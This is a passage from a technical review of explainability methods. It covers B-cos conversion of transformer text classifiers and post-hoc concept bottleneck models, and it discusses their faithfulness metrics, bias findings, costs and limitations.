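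A method that gives the same explanation for every class always scores 50%. If it places 80% of its attribution on the sports story, it scores 80% for "sports" and 20% for "technology", which average to 50%. Attention weights don't depend on the class, so they score 50% on all the datasets.

The joined texts have a fixed length (50 tokens for AG News, 256 for IMDB and 25 for HateXplain) and appear in random order. The tests use only texts that the ordinary model still classifies correctly, with at least 75% confidence, after shortening. Some tests are small, such as the HateXplain test for BERT, which has only 269 joined texts.

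### Comparison with post-hoc methods

The comparison covers six post-hoc methods. DecompX and Shapley value sampling are usually the strongest. DecompX tracks each token's contribution through the model layer by layer, and Shapley value sampling adds tokens in random orders and averages the effect of each one. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs for many partly masked copies of the text, sometimes does best.

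The table gives the best score from any post-hoc explanation method on the ordinary model, then the score of the converted model's own explanations. This is a demanding comparison because the best post-hoc method can differ from cell to cell.

| Model and dataset | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | SeqPG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 52.2 / 64.2 | 0.1 / −1.3 | 84.5 / 87.9 |
| BERT, IMDB | 58.3 / 74.2 | 2.4 / −2.9 | 71.3 / 70.4 |
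| BERT, HateXplain | 44.9 / 59.7 | 2.4 / −4.9 | 67.2 / 77.6 |
| DistilBERT, AG News | 52.6 / 61.9 | −0.6 / −1.0 | 82.6 / 86.8 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 63.3 / 76.3 | 2.9 / −1.3 | 70.3 / 72.7 |
| DistilBERT, HateXplain | 48.7 / 57.2 | 0.9 / −4.5 | 64.4 / 74.9 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 50.0 / 62.5 | −0.8 / −1.2 | 90.4 / 86.6 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 49.2 / 73.9 | 0.7 / −2.3 | 72.8 / 74.1 |
| RoBERTa, HateXplain | 46.9 / 51.3 | −1.4 / −5.2 | 70.2 / 74.0 |

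The converted models do better in 25 of the 27 comparisons. Both exceptions are on the sequence pointing game, where DecompX on the unconverted RoBERTa leads by almost four points on AG News, and Shapley value sampling on the unconverted BERT leads by about one point on IMDB.

Wang and colleagues also tested Saloss, an ordinary model whose training includes a penalty meant to make post-hoc explanations more faithful. Explanations of the Saloss version of RoBERTa scored higher than those of the converted version in three cases. DecompX reached 74.4% on the sequence pointing game for IMDB, and both DecompX (54.9) and Shapley value sampling (55.8) scored higher on comprehensiveness for HateXplain. The paper's claim that B-cos explanations are consistently more faithful on all models and datasets is therefore a little too strong, though they do score higher in most cases.

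Another BERT tested on HateXplain first selects the words to rely on and then classifies the text. Its developers had trained it on words that people marked as the reasons for a label. It was more accurate than the converted BERT (80.1% against 78.6%) but scored lower on comprehensiveness (36.1 against 59.7).

The comparisons in the table change both the model and the explanation method. An earlier version of the paper separates their effects by also applying the post-hoc methods to the converted RoBERTa. On HateXplain, Shapley value sampling scored 44.8 on comprehensiveness with the ordinary model and 51.5 with the converted one, about the same as the converted model's own explanations (51.3). On AG News, its score rose from 35.6 to 55.3, while the converted model's own explanations scored 62.5. Much of the gain in comprehensiveness therefore comes from how the converted model responds to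 masking, regardless of which method ranks the tokens. The model's own explanations have a clearer advantage on the sequence pointing game, scoring 86.6% on AG News against 72.7% for Shapley value sampling on the same converted model.

### Which of the changes matter

An ablation on HateXplain shows what each change contributes for BERT:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | SeqPG (%) |
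|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversion, B = 1.5 | 78.6 | 59.7 | −4.9 | 77.6 |
| B = 1 | 78.1 | 57.2 | −2.6 | 70.2 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy loss | 79.0 | 49.2 | −7.9 | 79.2 |
| Biases and head activation kept | 77.7 | 52.2 | −3.8 | 74.3 |
| Converted model, ordinary gradient × input | 78.6 | 44.9 | −0.6 | 53.6 |
| Ordinary model, its own W(x)x | 80.8 | 44.9 | 2.8 | 70.2 |

Binary cross-entropy is less clearly beneficial than the other changes. It raises comprehensiveness by about ten points, but the ordinary loss gives better results on the other two scores and slightly higher accuracy.

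In the fifth row, the converted model's explanations come from a standard "gradient × input" routine. This routine doesn't hold the input-dependent factors fixed, and its explanations are barely better than chance on the sequence pointing game. Anyone who converts a model also needs the modified backward pass.

The last row matters for deciding whether to convert at all, because the ordinary BERT's own W(x)x, which leaves out the bias term, scores 70.2% on the sequence pointing game with no loss of accuracy. That is higher than any of the six post-hoc methods on the same model, and no lower than the converted model at B = 1. For ResNet-18, the equivalent explanation scored about twice chance, and conversion raised it fourfold. Conversion has less to add in text because the baseline is much better. It gains 7 points on the sequence pointing game and 15 on comprehensiveness, and loses 2 points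 of accuracy. BERT's use of layer normalisation may be part of the reason, since Böhle and colleagues found that the bias term contributes very little in image classifiers with this kind of normalisation.

### Human ratings

Wang and colleagues asked five people to rate explanations of predictions for 50 posts from HateXplain and 50 stories from AG News. For each text, the raters saw four explanations of the same prediction in random order, one from the converted BERT and three from strong post-hoc methods on the ordinary BERT. They scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for how easy it was to understand and for how well it matched the reasoning a person would use.

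The B-cos explanations scored higher on both questions. The differences from all three methods were statistically significant after a correction for making six comparisons.

The study used only short texts, under 25 tokens for HateXplain and under 40 for AG News, on which both models made the same prediction, so it doesn't cover long documents or cases where conversion changed the answer. The ratings measure how clear and sensible an explanation looks. As the researchers note in their definitions, an explanation can be easy to understand and still misrepresent how the model reached its prediction. Testing whether the explanations help people predict the model's behaviour would give better evidence of whether they represent the model correctly.

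### The cost of an explanation

The B-cos explanation needs only one backward pass, while several post-hoc methods run the model many times for each text. The researchers timed them on IMDB reviews, one at a time, on an H100:

| Method | Seconds per text | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos | 0.08 | 2.8 |
| DecompX | 0.76 | 48.4 |
| LIME | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Shapley value sampling | 37.2 | 22.0 |
| Sequential Integrated Gradients | 67.5 | 29.1 |

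At these speeds, explaining 10,000 reviews would take about 13 minutes with B-cos, two hours with DecompX and more than four days with Shapley value sampling. The time for LIME and Shapley value sampling depends on how many samples the user chooses, here 3,000 for LIME and 25 for Shapley value sampling. Computing W(x)x for the ordinary model should take about as long as the B-cos explanation because it also takes a single backward pass.

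### The order of training

Wang and colleagues also tried two versions on IMDB that separate conversion from learning the task, with the same B = 1.25 as the merged version. In one, they fine-tuned BERT on film reviews and then converted it, as Arya and colleagues did with image classifiers. In the other, they converted BERT, continued its pre-training by having it fill in masked words in 25,000 Wikipedia sentences, and then fine-tuned it on the reviews.

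| Training | Epochs | Accuracy (%) | SeqPG (%) | Steps to best validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5 | 94.06 | – | 6,670 |
| Merged conversion and fine-tuning | 5 | 91.00 | 70.7 | 4,330 |
| Merged, from random weights | 5 | 88.25 | 60.9 | 4,330 |
| Fine-tuning, then conversion | 3 + 2 | 91.38 | 70.8 | 7,000 |
| Fine-tuning, then conversion | 5 + 5 | 91.27 | 70.8 | 10,000 |
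| B-cos pre-training, then fine-tuning | 3 + 2 | 90.50 | 68.5 | 7,000 |
| B-cos pre-training, then fine-tuning | 5 + 5 | 91.45 | 71.9 | 12,330 |
| B-cos pre-training, then fine-tuning | 20 + 5 | 92.87 | 75.0 | 37,000 |

The merged version needs the least training. Fine-tuning before conversion takes at least 6,000 steps in total and improves accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so a team that already has an ordinary sentiment classifier gains little by converting it instead of the pre-trained BERT.

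With 20 epochs of B-cos pre-training, accuracy rises to 92.87% and SeqPG to 75.0%, both the best of any converted version. This recovers more than half of the accuracy lost in conversion but takes about nine times as many steps as the merged version. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points between 10 epochs and 20, the longest setting tested, so longer pre-training might narrow the remaining gap of 1.2 points. The pre-training needs no labels, and one run would be enough for any number of tasks.

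The paper also presents the merged version as faster than ordinary fine-tuning. The step counts measure how soon each model reaches its own best validation score, and the converted model's best is three points lower, so the counts don't show that it reaches any given accuracy sooner.

### Why a high B hurts

Wang and colleagues varied B for BERT on HateXplain, averaging over three runs:

| B | Accuracy (%) | Comprehensiveness | SeqPG (%) | Entropy of the explanation |
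|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.6 | 55.1 | 69.8 | 3.09 |
| 1.25 | 79.2 | 59.0 | 77.3 | 2.79 |
| 1.5 | 78.1 | 59.6 | 77.8 | 2.58 |
| 2 | 77.5 | 54.4 | 76.8 | 2.28 |
| 2.5 | 73.6 | 27.1 | 77.3 | 1.89 |

Accuracy is higher at B = 1 than at B = 1.5 here, but in the ablation B = 1.5 was half a point better, so differences of that size are probably noise. The drop at B = 2.5 is much larger.

A high B lowers accuracy because it suppresses weak matches between weights and inputs. When the cosine between them is 0.1, a unit keeps 32% of its ordinary output at B = 1.5 and only 3% at B = 2.5. A model that has to classify a post from several weak clues therefore loses most of them. The researchers measured the cosines in every B-cos layer on 100 posts and found that at B = 2.5 the best-aligned weights matched their inputs more closely than at lower values, while others hardly matched theirs. They suggest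 that the weights specialise in particular patterns and match everything else poorly.

The explanations also become sparser as B rises, and entropy, which measures how widely the attributions spread over the tokens, falls steadily. Sparse explanations are easy to read, but they score badly on comprehensiveness. Suppose a post has 20 tokens and only two have attributions clearly above zero. Masking the top 10% removes those two. Masking the top 50% removes eight more, chosen almost arbitrarily because all the remaining scores are close to zero. Comprehensiveness averages over all these masking levels, so it falls.

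SeqPG hardly changes between B = 1.25 and B = 2.5, because it depends only on which text the positive attribution falls on. The researchers report that it also declines at high B, but by no more than about a point. For most purposes, they recommend a B between 1 and 2, with lower values for varied language such as forum posts.

### Amplified bias

Relying on fewer words can also make a model more biased. About 60% of the posts in HateXplain are toxic. At B = 2.5, the converted BERT classified posts as toxic much more often than the ordinary one, and it gave more attribution to the start and end markers, which carry no information about a post's content. Wang and colleagues conclude that the converted model had fitted the proportion of toxic labels in the data. They saw no such effect on AG News and IMDB, where the classes are balanced.

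They then looked at posts containing the word "black":

| | Posts with "black" labelled or predicted toxic (%) |
|---|---|
| Human labels | 49.02 |
| Ordinary BERT | 52.94 |
| Converted, B = 1 | 59.80 |
| Converted, B = 1.5 | 56.86 |
| Converted, B = 2.5 | 73.53 |

The smallest group that fits all five percentages has 102 posts. In a group of that size, the ordinary model would classify 54 posts as toxic, and the converted model would classify 58 as toxic at B = 1.5 and 75 at B = 2.5. The four-post difference at B = 1.5 is too small to show that moderate conversion makes the bias worse. The increase at B = 2.5 is much larger, but some of it probably comes from the model's general shift towards classifying posts as toxic. Comparing it with the increase for posts that don't contain "black" would show how much is specific to that word.

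In one example, a post complaining that America is racist towards black and Hispanic people is labelled "not toxic", but the converted models classify it as toxic, with 70% confidence at B = 1, 93% at B = 1.5 and almost 100% at B = 2.5. When the researchers changed "blacks" to "whites", the models' confidence that the post was toxic fell to 54%, 9% and 7%. At the two higher values of B, changing this one word reversed the prediction, and the attributions pointed to that word.

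A readable explanation is useful here because it lets a person spot the problem without the word swap. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) examined how well explanations of this general kind, which score the input tokens, help with bias in hate speech detection. The explanations were effective for identifying biased predictions, and using them as a training signal reduced bias while keeping a good balance with accuracy. But they were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Someone who converts a hate speech classifier should therefore compare prediction rates between groups as well as read the explanations.

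Some attributions look wrong even when the prediction is right. In one post that the converted BERT correctly classified as non-toxic, a placeholder for a user name got a high score, probably because it occurs often in the training data. In another, a racial slur counted as evidence that the post was not toxic. Phrases are also difficult because, although the total score for "not good" usually fits its meaning, the score for "good" alone is positive in some reviews and negative in others.

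### Models that generate text

Nearly all of this evidence comes from encoder models that classify texts. Wang and colleagues ran a first experiment on two small text generators, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights. They set B to only 1.1 because general language modelling is harder than a single classification task. They left the last layer, which scores the possible next words, unconverted because it shares its weights with the embeddings. They kept the ordinary cross-entropy loss because that layer's weights could grow without limit under binary cross-entropy. They then trained the converted models on web text, using 500,000 sentences for GPT-2 and 4 million for Llama.

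After conversion, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 3.10 to 3.04 for GPT-2 and rose from 2.51 to 2.64 for Llama. These values are so low that they are probably logarithms of the perplexity, in which case Llama's actual perplexity rose by about 14%. The original models had no extra training on this web text, so the comparison favors the converted ones.

The researchers tested the explanations on sentences in which one earlier word determines the right continuation. For example, a sentence mentions two friends and says that one gave something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. To explain why the model preferred the right word to a wrong one, the researchers subtracted the weights for the wrong word from those for the right one. An explanation scores 1 if it ranks the decisive earlier word first, 0.5 if second, 0.33 if third, and so on.

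On the task with the two friends, converted GPT-2 scored a perfect 1.0, as did two post-hoc methods on the original model. On a set of grammar tests, it averaged 0.756, against 0.739 for the best post-hoc method, but it scored highest on only two of the nine kinds of test. Converted Llama scored 0.99 on the task with the two friends, while the best post-hoc method scored 0.48. That gap overstates the advantage of conversion, because the two methods that did best on GPT-2 were not available for Llama.

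Conversion may also help these newer models less, because some of them are already close to dynamic linear. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) used unmodified Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, held the input-dependent factors fixed during the backward pass, and multiplied the resulting matrices by the input. This reproduced each model's output embedding with an error of about one part in a million, while the ordinary gradient did not reproduce it. Attributions for these models can therefore be complete without conversion. B-cos layers could still add alignment pressure, which makes the attributions easier to read, but that pressure is weak at B = 1.1.

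B-cos research in 2026 has focused on other kinds of network, such as the graph networks of Groß and colleagues and the image encoders that Maser and colleagues converted, so it is still unknown whether the method works on text generators much larger than a billion weights. Wang and colleagues expect token scores to be most useful when particular words provide the evidence, as in sentiment analysis or the detection of toxic posts. For fact checking or multi-step reasoning, they suggest explaining predictions through concepts or written reasons.

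## Adding a layer of named concepts to a frozen network

Attributions show which pixels or tokens influenced a decision, but not which of their properties mattered. A network that classifies skin lesions may give a dark patch a high score because of its colour, its outline or a hair lying across it. A concept bottleneck computes the class score as a sum of contributions from named properties, such as "irregular streaks" or "blue-whitish veil".

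Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020 and trained them on images in which people had labeled every concept. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) instead adds the concepts to a network that is already trained. Despite its name, the method converts the network rather than explaining it after the fact, because the altered network makes its predictions from the concepts.

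### Directions, projections and a sparse classifier

The backbone here is usually the trained network up to its last hidden layer. It stays frozen, so every image yields the same activations as before. The method then adds new layers on top in three steps:

1. Learn a direction for each concept. For "stripes", the researchers pass 50 images with stripes and 50 without through the backbone and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The direction is the vector perpendicular to the boundary. These images can come from a different dataset than the one the network was trained on.
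2. Project the activations onto each direction, which gives one score per concept.
3. Train a linear classifier that predicts the class from the concept scores. A penalty pushes many of its weights to zero, so that each class depends on few concepts.

Suppose an image has the activations (2, 1), the direction for "stripes" is (0.6, 0.8), and the direction for "red" is (0.8, −0.6). The score for "stripes" is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the score for "red" is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. If the class "zebra" has a weight of 1.5 on "stripes" and −0.5 on "red", its score is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. The concept scores explain the class score, but the backbone that computes the activations is as hard to interpret as before.

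If the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, the first step needs no example images, because the text encoder's embedding of the word "stripes" can serve as the direction.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the converted networks with the originals on six datasets:

| Dataset | Measure | Original (%) | Concepts only (%) | Concepts and residual part (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 88.8 | 77.7 | 87.1 |
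| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 70.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 |
| COCO-Stuff (objects in scenes) | mAP | 77.0 | 74.1 | 76.8 |
| CUB (200 bird species) | Accuracy | 61.2 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | AUROC | 96.3 | 94.7 | 96.2 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | AUROC | 82.1 | 73.6 | 80.1 |

Using only the concepts lowered performance by less than three points on the bird, scene and HAM10000 datasets. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell 18 points, probably because 170 general concepts such as "snow" and "blurriness" can't separate 100 fine-grained classes. With 527 concepts taken from CLIP's text encoder, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 52.0% to 60.0%. On ISIC, performance with eight concepts was 8.5 points below the original network's, which is hard to call a match, though the researchers count it as one.

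### The residual part

Another linear classifier, trained directly on the backbone's activations, can recover lost accuracy when its score is added to the score from the concepts. The concept weights stay fixed during this training, so the new classifier learns only to correct the concept part's mistakes. With it, every dataset in the table comes within about two points of the original model's accuracy.

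With a residual part added, the prediction no longer has to pass through the concepts. On CIFAR-100, 16 points of accuracy depend on the residual part. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that it mostly corrected wrong predictions and left confident ones unchanged, but they warn that it could dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

Editing a bottleneck's concept weights helped less when the model also had a residual part that bypassed the concepts. The researchers trained bottlenecks on images in which, for example, every table appeared with a dog, and tested them on tables without dogs. They then set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and enlarged the remaining weights to compensate. Averaged over ten such cases, this raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.0% without the residual part but only from 65.7% to 71.3% with it, presumably because the residual part still carried information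 about the removed concept.

In *Explain via Any Concept*, Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024) approximate each class's weights with a combination of text embeddings for concepts that the user chooses. They try to name the remainder by searching a large vocabulary for the closest concept, subtracting it and repeating until little is left. This requires features that match CLIP's, so they train the feature extractor instead of freezing it. Their model was 9% more accurate than earlier concept bottlenecks on the bird dataset. But as they point out, countless combinations of vectors can reproduce the same remainder, so the names the search finds are only one possible reading.

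### Concept labels from other models

Collecting example images for thousands of concepts is slow. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) use other models instead, and their method works with any backbone. They ask GPT-3 for the features, surroundings and broader categories of each class, then remove concepts that are too long, too similar to a class name or to each other, or absent from the training images.

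CLIP then scores every training image against every remaining concept. The researchers train one output per concept on top of the frozen backbone, so that its pattern of activation across the images resembles CLIP's scores for that concept. They discard any concept whose output matches CLIP's scores too weakly on held-out images. Finally, they fit a sparse classifier with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

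They also trained an equally sparse classifier directly on the backbone's activations, which separates the cost of the concepts from the cost of sparsity:

| Dataset | Concepts | Original (%) | Sparse classifier, no concepts (%) | Label-free bottleneck (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.8 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1 | 58.3 | 65.1 |
| CUB | 211 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 74.3 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 48.6 | 38.5 | 43.7 |
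| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 72.0 |

The bottleneck was 2.4 to 5.0 points less accurate than the original network. It beat the sparse classifier on three datasets but did worse on the bird dataset and ImageNet.

Oikarinen and colleagues report 74.3% accuracy on the birds, against 59.6% for the earlier method. Most of this gap comes from the baselines. Both teams took a ResNet-18 from the same public collection, already trained on the birds, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured its accuracy at 61.2% and Oikarinen and colleagues at 76.7%. Each method lost 2.4 points against its own baseline. The label-free method did this without the expert-chosen concepts that the earlier one used.

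### Correcting one concept and updating the rest

A user of a concept bottleneck can correct a wrongly predicted concept, and the classifier then recomputes the class. In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting "black wings" leaves "black tail" unchanged, although the two often occur together.

Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a small module that estimates how the concepts vary together. Suppose the network's raw scores for both concepts are −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 38%. Let each score have a variance of 1, and let their covariance be 0.6. If the user corrects "black wings" to a score of 3, the score for "black tail" becomes

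−0.5 + 0.6 × (3 − (−0.5)) = 1.6

This corresponds to a probability of 83%, so a single correction has fixed two concepts.

This method starts from a trained concept bottleneck, so it can be used after a conversion but not instead of one. Only the new module needs training, which took about 12 minutes, compared with more than two hours to train a similar model from scratch. On the bird dataset, accuracy before any corrections rose from 67.4% to 68.4%, and it also improved faster as users corrected more concepts. Switching the module off restores the original predictions exactly, which could matter if a regulator has already approved them. The experiments used only this one dataset.

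### Concept layers in language models

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) applies the label-free recipe to the text classifiers RoBERTa and GPT-2. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, and a sentence-embedding model scores each training text's similarity to each concept. The concept layer learns to reproduce these scores, and a sparse linear layer then predicts the class. Unlike the image methods, this one also trains the backbone while it learns the concepts.

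The basic version was 1 to 5 points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning. A correction to the concept scores closed the gap:

| Dataset | Fine-tuned RoBERTa (%) | Concept layer (%) | Concept layer, corrected scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 94.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.8 | 93.1 | 98.1 |
| AG News | 95.1 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| DBpedia (14 topics) | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.3 |

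ChatGPT generated the concepts class by class, so every concept belongs to one class. The correction uses the class labels to set a concept's score to zero for every text from any other class. This removes some errors but also some correct scores. A positive film review may mention a slow plot, but if "slow plot" is on the negative list, its target score becomes zero. The concept then partly means "this review is negative", so it predicts the class better but describes the text less accurately.

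Sun and colleagues asked people to judge how well texts matched the concepts those texts activated and to compare explanations from different models. The average rating was 1.5 times that of earlier concept-based text classifiers. The team also built a version that generates text and uses its concepts to detect toxic requests and steer the answers.

### Concepts from a sparse autoencoder

*FaCT* takes its concepts from the network's own activations. It starts from B-cos networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, so it doesn't convert an ordinary classifier, though a B-cosified network should in principle work equally well as a starting point.

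The researchers freeze the B-cos network and insert a sparse autoencoder between two of its layers. This small network reconstructs the activations at each image position by combining entries from a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384, with a limit of between 8 and 64 active at once. Each entry is a concept. The later layers receive only this reconstruction, so nothing bypasses the concepts. The autoencoder has no bias terms, so the concept contributions add up exactly to the class score, and the pixel contributions add up exactly to each concept's activation.

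Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 3% compared with the unaltered B-cos network. The researchers also measured whether each concept responds to the same kind of thing in different images. They compared the image regions behind the concept using DINOv2 features, with randomly placed regions as the zero point. The new concepts scored 0.37 on average, compared with 0.09 for the B-cos network's own channels. Volunteers in a 38-person study also found the new concepts easier to interpret.

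When the researchers deleted concepts in order of their contribution, accuracy fell faster than with other ways of ranking them. At one layer, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because a small set of concepts contributed to every decision. These concepts may partly substitute for the missing bias, as image edges did in some B-cos networks trained from scratch.

The dictionary entries have no names until someone assigns them. An automatic labelling method suggested "jerseys" and "balls" for two concepts that had led the network to confuse basketball with volleyball.

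The dictionary is not unique either. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) note in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that small changes in training can produce a very different dictionary that reconstructs the activations equally well. They propose checking whether a few entries, combined with positive weights, can reproduce the directions of human-labelled concepts. They treat the labelled concepts as only a partial reference, because people chose them and may have missed much of what the network represents.

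### Random concepts that classify almost as well

Most of these methods report accuracy as their main evidence of success. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested how strong that evidence is by building bottlenecks with meaningless concepts. They drew every concept direction at random, froze the directions and trained only the sparse classifier on top.

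On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the bird dataset and a synthetic dataset, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with named concepts, including the label-free kind, were only marginally more accurate than random ones with the same number of concepts.

For example, if we replace the two concepts with the sum and difference of the earlier activations (2, 1), we get (3, 1). We can recover the activations from these values, because half of 3 + 1 is 2 and half of 3 − 1 is 1. A classifier can therefore do with the sum and difference whatever it could do with the activations.

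In the earlier example, the score for "zebra" was 2.5. A weight of 1 on the sum and −0.5 on the difference gives the same score, 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the two classifiers agree on every other input too. If someone had labelled the sum "stripes" and the difference "red", the explanation for this image would attribute 3 to "stripes" and −0.5 to "red", the same as with the real concepts.

A bottleneck can preserve all the information in the backbone's activations even if it has fewer concepts than there are activations. Suppose the backbone has a third activation that always equals the sum of the other two, so the image has the activations (2, 1, 3). Two concepts are still enough, because the third activation can be computed from the other two. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that if the activations lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, m random directions are almost certain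 to be enough to recover them exactly, and a linear classifier can reproduce the original predictions.

The activations of real networks probably lie near a curved surface, which requires more directions. The number needed grows in proportion to the dimension of the surface, but only with the logarithm of the number of activations. The proof also lets the classifier use any weights, whereas a sparse classifier is limited to fewer nonzero weights. In the experiments, the random concepts did well even with a sparsity penalty.

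The label-free bottleneck for ImageNet has 4,505 concepts on top of a ResNet-50 with 2,048 activations. With that many concepts, even random directions would preserve all the information in the activations, so the model's 72.0% accuracy is not evidence that the output called "striped" responds to stripes. A random bottleneck of the same size is a useful control, and it takes little compute to train because only the classifier is trained.

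Concept leakage occurs when concept scores carry information beyond what their names mean. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) credits Margeloiu and colleagues with discovering it in 2021, in models that learn concepts and classes together. Mahinpei and colleagues then found it in models that learn the concepts first. The 2022 paper also uses a dataset in which the correct concept labels don't help predict the class, so a bottleneck that still predicts the class must be using leaked information.

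### Testing the concepts themselves

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if it predicts the true concepts as accurately as possible on the images of the actual task. Faithfulness usually means how well an explanation reflects the network's computation. A bottleneck can compute its class scores exactly as shown and still mislabel its concepts.

Testing this requires true concept labels, so the researchers used Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects that vary in shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. They trained a small backbone on images of several objects, then converted it to classify images of single objects into 36 classes. For each bottleneck, they compared the usual trained classifier with a fixed rule that maps the true combination of concepts to the right class and can't adapt to wrong concept scores.

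| How the concepts were learned | Concept accuracy on the task (%) | Class accuracy, trained classifier (%) | Class accuracy, fixed rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, several objects that all share the concept | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| True labels, several objects of which at least one has the concept | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| True labels, visually different images such as abstract patterns | 77 | 100 | 21 |
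| Task images, 25% random label noise | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The trained classifier scores 99% or 100% in every row, so its accuracy is no guide to which concepts are good. With the fixed rule, accuracy ranges from 100% to 4%, and guessing would give about 3%.

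Concept accuracy can also mislead. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, rarely detected the concepts in these drawings. Most concepts are absent from an image with a single object, so a layer that predicts "absent" nearly every time gets 85% of the labels right but is almost useless for classification.

### Concepts learned from shifted data

Concept predictions can be wrong because the example images differ from the task images. Suppose the first activation measures redness, and in the example images it is 2 for red objects and 0 for others, so the learned boundary is 1. If a different background adds 2 to this activation in every task image, the values become 4 and 2. Both are above the boundary, so the layer labels everything red.

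In this example, the direction is right and only the boundary is wrong. Something similar probably happened in the second row of the table, where the learned directions almost matched the true ones (average cosine 0.97) but concept accuracy was only 70%. The fixed rule still reached 99%, presumably because the concepts kept their relative order. With the abstract patterns, the directions were wrong (average cosine 0.47). That layer was 98% accurate on images like those it had learned from, so a test on held-out example images would not have revealed the problem.

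Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a check that needs no concept labels for the task. They train a classifier to tell the example images from the task images by their activations, and convert its error rate ε into a measure of distance:

2 × (1 − 2ε)

If the classifier can only guess, ε is 0.5 and the distance is 0. If it misclassifies 5% of images, the distance is 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. A theorem from domain adaptation research gives an upper bound on the concept error, and this bound rises with the distance. The bound is useful only if a concept means the same thing in both sets of images and a single decision boundary could work for both.

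On Elements, the correlation between the distance and the rise in concept error was above 0.9. The researchers repeated the test on the birds with concepts from Broden, a collection of images labelled with objects, parts and textures that Yuksekgonul and colleagues had also used. They matched equivalent concepts across the two datasets, such as "bill" and "beak", and found a correlation above 0.85.

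### Systematic errors in concept labels

Labelling the task images avoids the shift, but the labels then usually come from a model such as CLIP, which makes mistakes. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Training a linear concept layer on the wrong labels gives the same result as training it on the right ones if the label errors, multiplied by each activation, average to zero over the images.

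Suppose a model has to label images that contain a boat, and one activation is 2 in two images with water and 0 in all others. If the model wrongly labels one water image "boat" and misses a real boat in the other, the errors are +1 and −1, and the sum of activation times error is 2 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 0. If it wrongly labels both "boat", the sum is 4, and the concept layer learns to treat water as evidence of a boat.

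Random flips also do little harm. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, the best prediction is a 75% probability for an image that has the concept and 25% for one that doesn't, so a 50% cutoff still classifies both correctly. This fits the row with random noise, where concept accuracy was still 98%.

The errors of all three labelling models correlated with the backbone's activations on Elements and on the first 50 bird concepts. In a control with 40% of the labels flipped at random, the number of significant correlations was no higher than expected by chance. Elements exaggerates the problem for Grounding DINO, which was trained on natural photographs rather than geometric shapes on white backgrounds, but the problem also occurs with the bird photographs.

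The correlation is a poor guide to choosing a labelling model, however. Its average was lowest for Grounding DINO (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), so the researchers conclude that Grounding DINO is preferable by this criterion. But the bottleneck trained on Grounding DINO's labels did worst under the fixed rule. The correlation ignores the size of the errors, and measuring it requires the true concept labels that the method was meant to do without.

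### Replies from defenders of concept bottlenecks

Most answers to the criticism by Schmalwasser and colleagues are older than the criticism itself, because leakage was already a known problem. A common one is to use fewer concepts, since a short list leaves less room for hidden information. The paper on VLG-CBM, the method that takes its labels from Grounding DINO, proposed comparing bottlenecks at the same number of effective concepts, which is the number of concepts each class score depends on.

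*AnyBottle* (2026) builds a short list of concepts on a frozen backbone. It starts from a pool of concepts, such as the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, and repeatedly adds the one that best explains the remaining disagreement between the bottleneck and an unrestricted classifier. On six image datasets and two text datasets, it used fewer concepts than other methods that don't need human labels, its concepts were more consistent, and its accuracy stayed close to that of the unrestricted classifier. A short list limits leakage but doesn't guarantee that the concepts are named correctly, because the method selects them for how well they reproduce another model's predictions.

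Another remedy is to pass only yes-or-no concepts to the classifier. Scores of 2.0 and 2.3 for "stripes" both become "yes", so the classifier can't get other information from the difference between them. Hoffmann and colleagues build on this design. It reduces leakage but can't correct wrong concepts, which are an independent problem. On Elements, the classifier used leaked information even when the concept layer was perfectly accurate.

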